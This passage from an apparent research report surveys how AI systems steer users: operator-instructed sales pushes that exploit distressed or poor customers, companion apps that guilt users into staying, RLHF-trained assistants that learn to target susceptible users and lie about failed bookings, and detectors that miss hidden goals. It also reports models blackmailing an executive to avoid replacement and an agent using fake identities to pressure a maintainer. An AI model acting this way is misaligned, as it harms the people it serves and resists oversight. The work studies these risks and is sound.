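In the nine open models, the overt goal produced a targeting effect of 10.4 points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for those in distress. With the incentive, these rose to 15.8 and 11.6. Whether customers had anyone to ask made no difference. For customers who said they didn't understand the subject, the effect was −3.4 points, so the models exploited them less than customers who claimed to know it, possibly because claiming to know a subject invites flattery.

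The effect also depended on the operator's goal. When the operator wanted to make a more expensive or quicker sale, a customer's distress added 14.5 points and shortage of money only 5.7. When the operator wanted the customer to skip a protective step, such as having a used car inspected, shortage of money added 12.7 points and distress only 1.7. The models evidently tailored their arguments, reassuring anxious customers and telling those short of money that they would save.

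GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever followed the goal. GPT-5.4-mini followed it less than a third of the time, and exploited customers less when they were short of money. When told to sell seat selection for $120, it advised one customer who was short of money not to pay. OpenAI's training is the most likely explanation, though the models might also have recognised that the test was artificial. Newer models are not always safer. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the experiment, had targeting effects of 19.4 points for distress and 21.6 for money.

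The researchers measured assistants' replies to one invented message and involved no real customers, so their figures don't show how many people would have taken the voucher. The goal they set also always conflicted with the model's own recommendation. GPT-6.1-sol might promote an option much more often when it rates that option about as highly as the alternative.

### Detecting the push from the conversation

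An outside auditor sees the conversation but not the company's prompt. Jiang and colleagues trained small language models to classify, from a reply alone, whether an attempt to persuade the customer exploited their situation or argued on the merits. The best of these models were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 83% when the models were also given the customer's message. General-purpose models without training for this task averaged at most 62%.

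The same sentence can be exploitative or harmless depending on the customer's message. An offer to spread the cost over a year is only a payment option for a rich customer, but it uses a poor customer's difficulty as a selling point. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors on replies whose label depended on the preceding message. Detectors given only the reply did no better than chance, while one given both the message and the reply was right 96% of the time.

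An auditor would also have to find exploitative pushes among many innocent replies. Such pushes made up 9.1% of a set that combined replies written with no goal and replies written with an overt goal. The best detector found 67% of the pushes, and 65% of the replies it flagged were exploitative. In every 1,000 replies, it would flag about 93 (61 exploitative pushes and 32 false alarms) and miss 30 exploitative pushes.

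Detectors do worse on customers unlike those in their training data. Jiang and colleagues measured how often a detector scored a random exploitative push above a random non-exploitative one, where guessing would get 50%. Leaving one of the four customer situations out of training lowered this score from 84% to 73%. Detectors also missed 28.6% of the exploitation of customers who were short of money, compared with 10.4% for other customers, perhaps because sympathetic and exploitative replies share many of the same words.

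The worst failure came when a separate detector had to distinguish pushes caused by an operator's goal from those models make unprompted. When the prompt ordered the assistant to hide its goal, this detector scored only 61% on open models and 53% on closed ones. Two human annotators correctly judged 56% and 66% of the hidden cases. Training on examples of several prompt styles raised the score on closed models to 84%, but new ways of hiding the goal still reduced it. An auditor can therefore often show that a reply exploited the customer but not that the company asked for it.

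### A platform that knows which products only look good

The assistants in this experiment had no information about how earlier customers had fared, but large platforms often do. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) work out when that information helps the customer and when it hurts.

In their model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Each product is good or bad. A user who buys a bad one eventually gets bad news about it, unless the product is "glossy", meaning something about it hides the fault. Gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. A credit card whose costs arrive late is glossy for a long time. So is the airline's voucher, if customers discover its conditions only when they try to book.

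Before AI, neither the platform nor its users know which products are glossy. With AI, the platform can tell from the behaviour of similar customers. In the model, users' only mistake is not realising that the platform knows this, so they learn nothing from what it chooses to offer them.

Suppose that out of 100 products, 50 are good, 25 are bad but glossy, and 25 are bad and not glossy. A platform that avoids the glossy ones picks from the other 75, which raises the user's chance of getting a good product from one half to two thirds. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the helpfulness effect.

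The platform can also do the opposite and steer the user to a glossy product that is bad, which is called the manipulation effect. If gloss never wore off, 75 of the 100 products would never produce bad news, and 50 of those would be good. A user who had bought a product for years without trouble would therefore think it had a two-thirds chance of being good, and would pay accordingly, even though the product would certainly be bad if the platform had deliberately picked a glossy one. A glossy product can be the safer source of income for the platform, because a product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of disappointing the user and ending the sales.

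Which effect is larger depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off within days, the platform gains little from offering a bad product, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that users are then better off with an informed platform. If it lasts long enough, users are worse off. The platform's profits rise in both cases. With lasting gloss, a larger range of products also harms users, because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from.

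The result depends heavily on users' one mistake, which is not knowing that the platform can see gloss. Users who knew this would treat its recommendation as a possible warning. The model also has only one platform, whereas a real customer can buy elsewhere or read a review. Still, the model explains why better prediction can help customers choosing biscuits but harm them when they are choosing a pension.

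### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer an AI friend or partner, and most earn more from people who stay longer, through subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye.

OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with each app's chatbot and then saying it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to delay the user, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or describing the chatbot grabbing their arm. They found such tactics in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, used none. The reported average of 37% excludes Flourish.

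Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so the pattern fits a commercial explanation, though one app is a small comparison group. The audit also can't show that any company told its chatbot to behave this way. Users write the characters on Character.ai, and training that rewards long conversations could produce the same replies without such an instruction.

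In an experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye, they stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Four other replies, which were more forceful and included the one about the arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

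The hint kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while the forceful replies mostly drew annoyed or polite answers. People did not stay for enjoyment. Among those who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. An app that only counts messages would count those messages as engagement.

In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others, especially when the chatbot's messages were needy or coercive. A company that judges its chatbot by short-term usage time could therefore adopt a tactic that loses customers later.

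### Advertising in ChatGPT

General assistants have begun to carry advertising too. OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. By 21 October they were running in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 companies had bought them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. The ads appear only on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. OpenAI said in August that the ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

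Before it began testing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI published rules for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* reported in January that the company had promised to label ads clearly, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. OpenAI also said it would not sell conversations to advertisers, or show ads to users it believed to be under 18 or in conversations about sensitive topics such as health and politics. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier warned that it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT tells people what to buy.

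The company repeated the promise about answers in October, when it announced ads next to generated images. It also described controls meant to keep ads away from prompts by emotionally vulnerable users, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*.

Under these rules, ChatGPT itself has no sales goal, because the ad appears below an answer that would have been the same without it. Anyone can check whether ads are labeled, but checking whether they affect the answers would require comparing many matched conversations with and without ads.

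Two newer plans come closer to a persuasive assistant. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers. Such an agent presumably works for the business that pays for it, although users may well know that. OpenAI also says it is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026).

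Advertisers are also getting better feedback. They can send purchase records to OpenAI's ad system, and some are trying experiments that compare regions to estimate how many sales the ads caused. That estimate is a treatment effect, so it is far more useful for steering than a count of clicks.

The rules cover ads in ChatGPT. An airline that puts a language model on its own website writes its own prompt.

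### Placing a product and arguing for it

Whether an assistant displays a sponsored product or argues for it makes a large difference. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two experiments in early 2026 in which 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. They used either a search page or a chat assistant running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Software randomly chose a fifth of the books to sponsor, so a reader who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

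The last column of the table shows how well people identified the sponsored books. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias, and the column gives the average score.

| How people chose a book | Picked a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
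| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made no clear difference to the share of people who picked a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade. The models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and added doubts and caveats about the unsponsored one. Conversations with more of these tactics were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers didn't vary the tactics, so they can't be sure that the tactics caused it.

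An operator that hides its goal from users seems to influence them less. Compared with neutral chat, open persuasion added 34 percentage points and hidden persuasion added about 14. The open models in Jiang and colleagues' experiment also pushed users about half as often when told to conceal the goal.

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear difference between the groups, and the researchers conclude that persuasion had created genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because most people preferred a dollar to a book with an average price of $7.40, which suggests that few cared much which book they had picked. When the researchers revealed the persuasion, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a seventh.

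Readers who followed the assistant also probably lost little, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse on average than the others. A company that sponsored its least suitable products could do more harm, though it might find them harder to sell.

### The comparison with ordinary salesmanship

Shop assistants on commission do many of these things. They steer customers towards more expensive goods, notice who is nervous and don't mention the cheaper shop next door. One could reasonably object that a chat assistant with a sales goal is no different from a human salesperson, and that anyone using an airline's chat window should expect it to serve the airline.

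The objection is right about much of the behaviour. Judging from the rates that Jiang and colleagues published, when the open models had no goal or an overt one, only about a quarter of their pushes exploited the customer's situation. The rest were closer to normal sales talk. Companies have also long paid for prominent placement, which had very little effect in the book experiments.

But the objection assumes that customers know about the seller's interest and allow for it. In the book experiments, only 22% of the people who used an openly persuasive model reported noticing any bias. Others learned about the sponsorship from the warning and the labels, and more than half of them still picked a sponsored book. Some may have been happy to, since a sponsored book can be good. Still, the result gives little reason to think that knowing about the commission is enough to protect customers.

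The adviser's role may matter more. People go to a shop to buy things, but they go to a general assistant for help with almost anything, including deciding whether to buy at all. If an assistant has helped someone understand a blood test, they may also trust it when it later recommends a mattress. Nobody has yet measured how much trust carries over, as the book experiments covered a single session.

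An assistant's sales pitch is also harder for outsiders to notice, because it appears on one customer's screen and may differ for the next customer. Other customers and colleagues can overhear a salesperson, and a rival or a journalist can photograph a misleading poster. Chat leaves a transcript, which in principle makes it easier to audit than spoken sales talk, but the operator usually controls the full set of transcripts.

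A thousand salespeople would also differ in how they reacted to a bad instruction. Some would refuse to tell a customer with a head injury to sleep it off, and one might report the instruction to a newspaper. An operator's instruction to a model applies to every conversation at once, and whether the model complies depends largely on its training. This can work in the customer's favour, as it did with GPT-6.1-sol, but the customer rarely knows which model is answering.

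Adaptive sales talk can be hard to distinguish from good service. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants readily objected to false authority and obvious commercial motives, but often saw flattery and politeness as normal chatbot behaviour. They could also compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which a customer in a chat window cannot do.

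## Steering that arises from training or from the system's own goals

A system can steer its users without an instruction like the airline's. If its engineers train it only to get clicks, and users would click more if their tastes were different, training can favour behaviour that changes those tastes.

In a simple example, a video feed shows one item at each step. Item A is a news report that the user likes, and it earns the feed 1 point every time. Item B is a conspiracy video that the user mostly dislikes, so it earns only 0.2 points. But it shifts the user's taste, and from then on the feed earns 1.5 points at every step by showing similar videos.

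| Steps that count towards the score | Item A every time | Item B, then more like it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 13.7 |

The planning horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count. Over *H* steps, A earns *H* points and B earns 0.2 + 1.5(*H* − 1), so B earns more once *H* reaches 3. Many systems have no fixed last step and multiply each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. A then earns a total of 1/(1 − γ) and B earns 0.2 + 1.5γ/(1 − γ). B earns more when γ is above about 0.62, and values of 0.9 or higher are common.

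Nothing in this score refers to the user's taste. Changing it pays only because the changed user earns the feed more points.

### When an objective rewards influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this idea into a definition. They compare how a user's state of mind would develop if the system did nothing with how it develops under the policy that is best for the system's score. The objective contains an influence incentive if, for every best policy π*,

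P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

Here θ is the user's state of mind at each step, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The condition has to hold for every best policy, because if even one of them left the user alone, the system could influence people but would gain nothing by it. In the two-item example, the incentive exists at three steps but not at two.

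They also prove that a long enough horizon always creates the incentive to influence the user if the system's long-run average reward is higher after the user changes than the best it could get without the change. In the example, these averages are 1.5 and 1. The proof assumes that the user has only two possible states of mind and never changes back, and that the system's actions have deterministic results.

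Real people's tastes change back, which can remove the incentive. If the user's old taste returned after a single step, the feed would alternate between 0.2 and 1.5, averaging 0.85, and would do better by showing the news.

Shortening the horizon does not always help, because some influence increases reward immediately. Suppose an ordinary headline scores 1 point at every step, while a clickbait headline scores 1.2 today but disappoints the user, so every later step scores 0.7. A feed that maximizes its score over one step picks the clickbait, but one that maximizes over two steps picks the ordinary headline, which totals 2.0 points instead of 1.9. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

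The definition does not determine which influence is bad. In the paper's main example, a system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. Bob never wants to see these videos now, but would always want to after he is converted. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first video and gains 100 for each later one, so its total is positive from the third step. A recommender that scores each click by the user's tastes at that moment counts the converted Bob's clicks as success.

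Developers often train chat assistants on ratings from people who have already read the replies, which can make the problem worse. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring everything by the user's final state of mind, so that the opinion Bob held beforehand doesn't count. The system then gets a higher score for converting him, even if it looks only one step ahead.

### Incentives that training finds by accident

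A system may have an incentive but never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the system's score, revealed if the learning method would discover the behaviour given enough training, and pursued if the finished system does it. Engineers often rely on incentives not being revealed, for instance by having a system learn only from immediate rewards.

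Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this is with a small game in which a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating subtracts half a point now and adds a full point in the next round, so it resembles item B. They set the program to count only points from the current round, which should make it defect every time.

Simple learning methods behaved as intended. The experimenters then trained many programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. No program looked ahead, but those that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores when the programs were compared, so they were more likely to be copied.

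Another standard method, Q-learning, failed the test without any copying. In three of five runs, it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. A program that is cooperating now probably also cooperated in the previous round and is now receiving the reward for that, so it wrongly attributes the reward to its current choice. The store that judged its messages by a salesperson's records made much the same mistake.

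These programs are tiny, and none of them influenced a person. But the result undermines the common assurance that a system trained only on immediate results can't learn to change its users for later gain.

### Recommenders in simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a simple news recommender. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the recommendations came back less often. Training with the copying method made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This difference appeared only in recommenders that were already right more than 60% of the time.

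Part of the change was in who used the service. A recommender can become more accurate without changing anyone's mind, by driving away the people it predicts badly. In the simulation, one type of user usually ended up dominating. An analyst who looked only at average tastes could mistake this change in users for persuasion.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a recommender that planned further ahead. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earned a point per click. The simulation assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more attached to their own, an effect that some studies of social media have reported.

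A strongly left-wing user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones. Showing a right-wing post instead of a left-wing one gave up 0.3 expected clicks, but made the user more likely to click on later left-wing posts, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learned through Q-learning to exploit this. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring the user's politics, the second quarter showing mostly right-wing posts, and the second half showing left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not polarise the centrist, since doing so could not increase its clicks.

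Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for steering that a recommender system learns through training. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if the same training would have led to different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change users. The test is strict because it excludes systems that change people by accident. It is also hard to apply outside a simulation, since nobody can retrain a real feed on users whose tastes never change.

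Surprisingly, the polarising strategy earned about as much reward as a crude rule that recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stayed with whichever source had the best click rate. Training still produced polarisation in every repeat run, so it may not find a harmless policy even when one would do about as well.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger gain in engagement. Its simulated users chose more consistently when they had certain tastes, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. A recommender that planned ahead pushed users towards those tastes and scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by users' original tastes, however, its recommendations scored −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the short-sighted one. The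 short-sighted recommender also shifted tastes, but less.

A recommender trained only on a learner model, which was built from records of past choices, still scored 6.40 with the original simulated users. The records a platform already holds might therefore be enough to find a policy that changes users' tastes. The researchers, however, wanted to use the learner model to detect such policies before deployment.

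All these results come from simulations whose designers decided how content changes people. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which a recommender would act on the incentive. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary learning methods can exploit content's effect on people where it exists, but they don't show how large that effect is in real users.

### What experiments on real feeds found

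The best evidence that a feed can change political opinions comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* reports 4,965 participants.

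*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports an experiment in which users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The experiment found no effect on which party they identified with.

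Switching the algorithm off had little effect because, according to the University of St.Gallen, people kept following the accounts they had found through it. This is a real case of the hard-to-reverse influence that the theorem assumes. It may also explain why earlier experiments that turned off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found almost no change in political attitudes, since the participants had already used those feeds for years.

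Experiments on video recommendations have found smaller effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 people recommendations designed to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes, and found only limited effects on polarization. But people watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, compared with seven weeks on X.

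Another study suggests that YouTube's recommender may even steer some people away from radical content. Its co-author Manoel Ribeiro said that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less of this content than they normally do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). This finding is about what people watch and doesn't show whether the videos change their minds.

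None of these experiments tested for an influence incentive. Nature Asia reports that X's algorithm showed more posts from conservatives and activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. If the algorithm favored those posts only because they attracted more clicks, users' opinions could have changed as a side effect. To establish an incentive, researchers would need to show that users became more profitable because their opinions had changed, and that the algorithm had learned from this. They could test this by randomly assigning real users to two feeds that differ only in how far ahead their algorithms were trained to optimize.

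### Assistants trained on users' approval

A company can train a chat assistant on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies, which cost the company nothing and reflect what customers like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from these ratings.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round of training, the model talked to thousands of simulated users, who rated the conversations. The researchers then trained it to write more like the best-rated conversations and less like the worst-rated ones, and used the updated model in the next round. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated the users in all four settings of the experiment, but in the advice setting GPT-4o-mini, a small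 OpenAI model, gave the ratings.

| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or theft | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking travel or tickets | Not hearing about a booking error | Claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | The conversation, if they had taken the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
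| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed it.

The advice setting is the clearest case of steering because its users were undecided. The assistant greatly increased the share who made the harmful choice. But Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up was unrealistic, since every simulated user who made that choice had a good experience. Real people who try gambling may lose their money before they next rate a reply.

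Little of this required planning. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and the model only had to produce, by chance, a reply that was slightly more harmful and slightly better rated, which training then reinforced. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase. They expect better training methods to make manipulation over longer conversations more effective, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

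### Finding the few users who reward it

Most people would probably not give a therapist a thumbs-up for recommending alcohol. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users susceptible to harmful advice and had the rest reward good advice. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else.

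Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible. These users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of good advice 40% of the time. The other 980 approve of encouragement 20% of the time and of good advice 80% of the time.

| What the assistant does | Approvals per 1,000 users |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 214 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 792 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 802 |

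Targeting adds only ten approvals, but no other policy scores higher. The assistant must be able to tell the groups apart. In the experiment, it received notes on each user's history and character, and susceptible users' notes described traits such as being easily convinced by the therapist. The researchers report that targeting also emerged when the notes didn't mention gullibility. A commercial assistant that remembers past conversations could have similar clues.

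This assistant had learned a crude predictive model of choice, even though nobody built one. Its policy distinguished people who would approve of a harmful reply from people who wouldn't. It predicted ratings, but a system rewarded for purchases or votes could learn the same kind of distinction.

General safety tests mostly missed the problem. On public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree), the assistants often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy assistant scored the same as the original model. This is unsurprising, because the benchmarks contained few people like those the assistant had learned to target.

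### Remedies that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly, while scores on the safety benchmarks improved. A developer relying on those scores would have overestimated the model's safety.

The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the assistant could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant instead learned to make users doubt whether they wanted the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. This tactic is harder to catch than a lie about a booking, which a traveller would discover by the time they reached the airport.

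The researchers then asked a trained assistant to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful replies by saying that they were good for the user, and sometimes described manipulating the user for the user's own benefit. This reasoning may not reflect how the assistant arrived at its reply. The assistant had not written out reasoning during training, so the excuses seem to have developed along with the harmful behaviour.

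### Later evidence and real people

The main weakness of this work is that all the ratings came from simulated users. These were language models prompted on what to reward, and language models imitate people imperfectly. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give similar feedback. This argument is reasonable for flattery and for bookings, where the user can't see the error, but less certain for the more extreme therapy cases.

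*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and co-authors, 2024) reports a related experiment with real evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training a model on people's judgements. After a model was trained this way, evaluators with limited time accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 points on programming problems. The stakes were low and the model had no information about individual evaluators, so the experiment supports the claim that training on human judgements can teach a model to mislead people, but not the claim that the model would learn to target each person differently.

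In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for simulated audiences. When the models marketed products, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. The pattern seen with thumbs-up ratings also appeared with sales, though again without real customers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

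The closest case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the model praised nearly everything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

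The episode shows that a company can unintentionally ship a model with this fault to a very large number of people. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear from this episode how much of the fault came from user ratings.

Sycophancy is also weak evidence for steering based on prediction. If most people prefer compliments to criticism, training can make the model more complimentary to everybody without it estimating how any particular person will react. The swap test described earlier would reveal this, since a compliment written for one user would please another about as much. The model also doesn't need to plan ahead, because users can give each compliment a thumbs-up right away.

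Flattery also does not steer users towards any one choice. It makes people more confident in whatever they already favour, which could be quitting a job in one conversation and keeping it in the next. This can seriously harm someone who, for example, has decided to stop taking their medicine. But it differs from the behaviour of the airline's assistant, which pushed every customer towards the voucher, and of Williams and colleagues' therapy assistant, which treated people differently according to how they would respond.

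### The argument about a system's own goals

The steering described so far came from an instruction or from a score used in training. A more speculative argument is that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by taking actions such as running programs and sending messages, would have reason to influence people whatever their goals were.

Most long tasks depend on other people's decisions, such as whether to approve a payment, accept new code or leave the agent running overnight. An agent that can change those decisions is more likely to finish, so influence over people is useful for almost any task, much as money is. If an agent had a lasting goal of its own, it would also have reason to influence anyone who might retrain it or switch it off. Krueger and colleagues note that incentives of this kind are central to many worries about advanced AI, citing Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom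 (2014).

Kasirzadeh and Evans take a precise definition of an instrumental goal from Tom Everitt and co-authors. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its expected reward. They add that meeting this condition means only that an agent could learn to pursue the event, not that it will, a distinction the general argument often omits.

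One objection is that an agent can influence people without manipulating them. It can explain why the payment is necessary, and honesty may work better over a long project. Suppose an honest request has a 60% chance of approval and a misleading one has an 80% chance, but the project fails if anyone discovers the deception. If the chance of discovery is above 25%, honesty is more likely to succeed. The argument is therefore strongest where people can't check what an agent tells them.

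Others object that the argument assumes an agent cares only about outcomes. Developers also train language models on how to behave, so a model might learn to respect a refusal as firmly as it learns to finish a task. This is a good reply to the claim that manipulation is inevitable. But Williams and colleagues started with a model trained to behave safely, and rewarding it for something else weakened the effects of that training within a few rounds.

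It is also unclear whether today's models have lasting goals. A model that starts each conversation afresh gains nothing later from winning a user's trust now. This argument is weaker for models that have memory or work on longer tasks, and the cooperation game showed that training for the short term does not guarantee short-term behaviour. But the program in that game only gave up half a point to benefit in its next round, which is very far from pursuing a secret long-term goal.

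### A task pursued badly or a goal of the system's own

Anthropic's blackmail experiments are often cited as evidence of such goals. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the company gave models control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

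The threat depended on a prediction that the executive would rather cancel the replacement than face exposure. It was coercion rather than manipulation because he could see exactly what the threat was meant to achieve. The models made the threat without being instructed to.

But in that version the instructions had given the model a goal that conflicted with the firm's new plans, so it could have been defending its assigned task rather than its own survival. That explanation fits less well for the models that also made threats when only replacement was at stake. The experimenters had deliberately left the models few other options. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario seemed real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested.

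In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent in one of its tests had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into a shared program. The maintainer refused, but the attempt was still manipulation by this report's definition, because fake identities hide who is asking and can make one request look like the opinion of several people.

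The agent's conduct is not enough to show that it has a goal of its own. An agent whose task is to get a change accepted, and which has learned to keep trying after a refusal, might invent supporters for the same reason that the booking assistant invented a successful booking. It would then be pursuing its assigned task badly. This could harm the maintainer as much as if the agent had its own goal, but the developer could address it by changing the task, the agent's permissions or the training that rewarded persistence.

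To test which explanation is right, a tester could give the agent the opposite task of keeping the change out of the program. If the agent then invents opponents of the change, it is serving whatever task it receives. If it quietly keeps promoting the change, the goal probably came from somewhere else. The tester would then need to rule out a habit from training by checking whether the agent finds new ways to promote the change when its usual method stops working. Asking the agent for its reasons would help less, given how readily the therapy assistant gave kind explanations for harmful advice.

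## What limits, reveals or prevents steering

The maintainer in the UK test refused the change even though the agent had invented people to ask for it. Many attempts to change people's choices probably fail as simply as this one did. The largest body of evidence on how well people resist comes from research on nudges, the small changes to the setting in which people choose that Thaler and Sunstein popularized.

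### How much nudges do on average

*The effectiveness of nudging*, by Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, pooled more than 200 studies with over two million participants and found that nudges had an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. If half of a cafeteria's customers would choose the salad without a nudge, an effect of 0.43 would raise that share to about two thirds.

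But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so the published average is probably too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* by combining many models of how studies go unpublished, with the most weight on those that predict the data best.

| Kind of nudge | Average *d* before correction | After correction (95% range) |
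|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Information, such as what other people do | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

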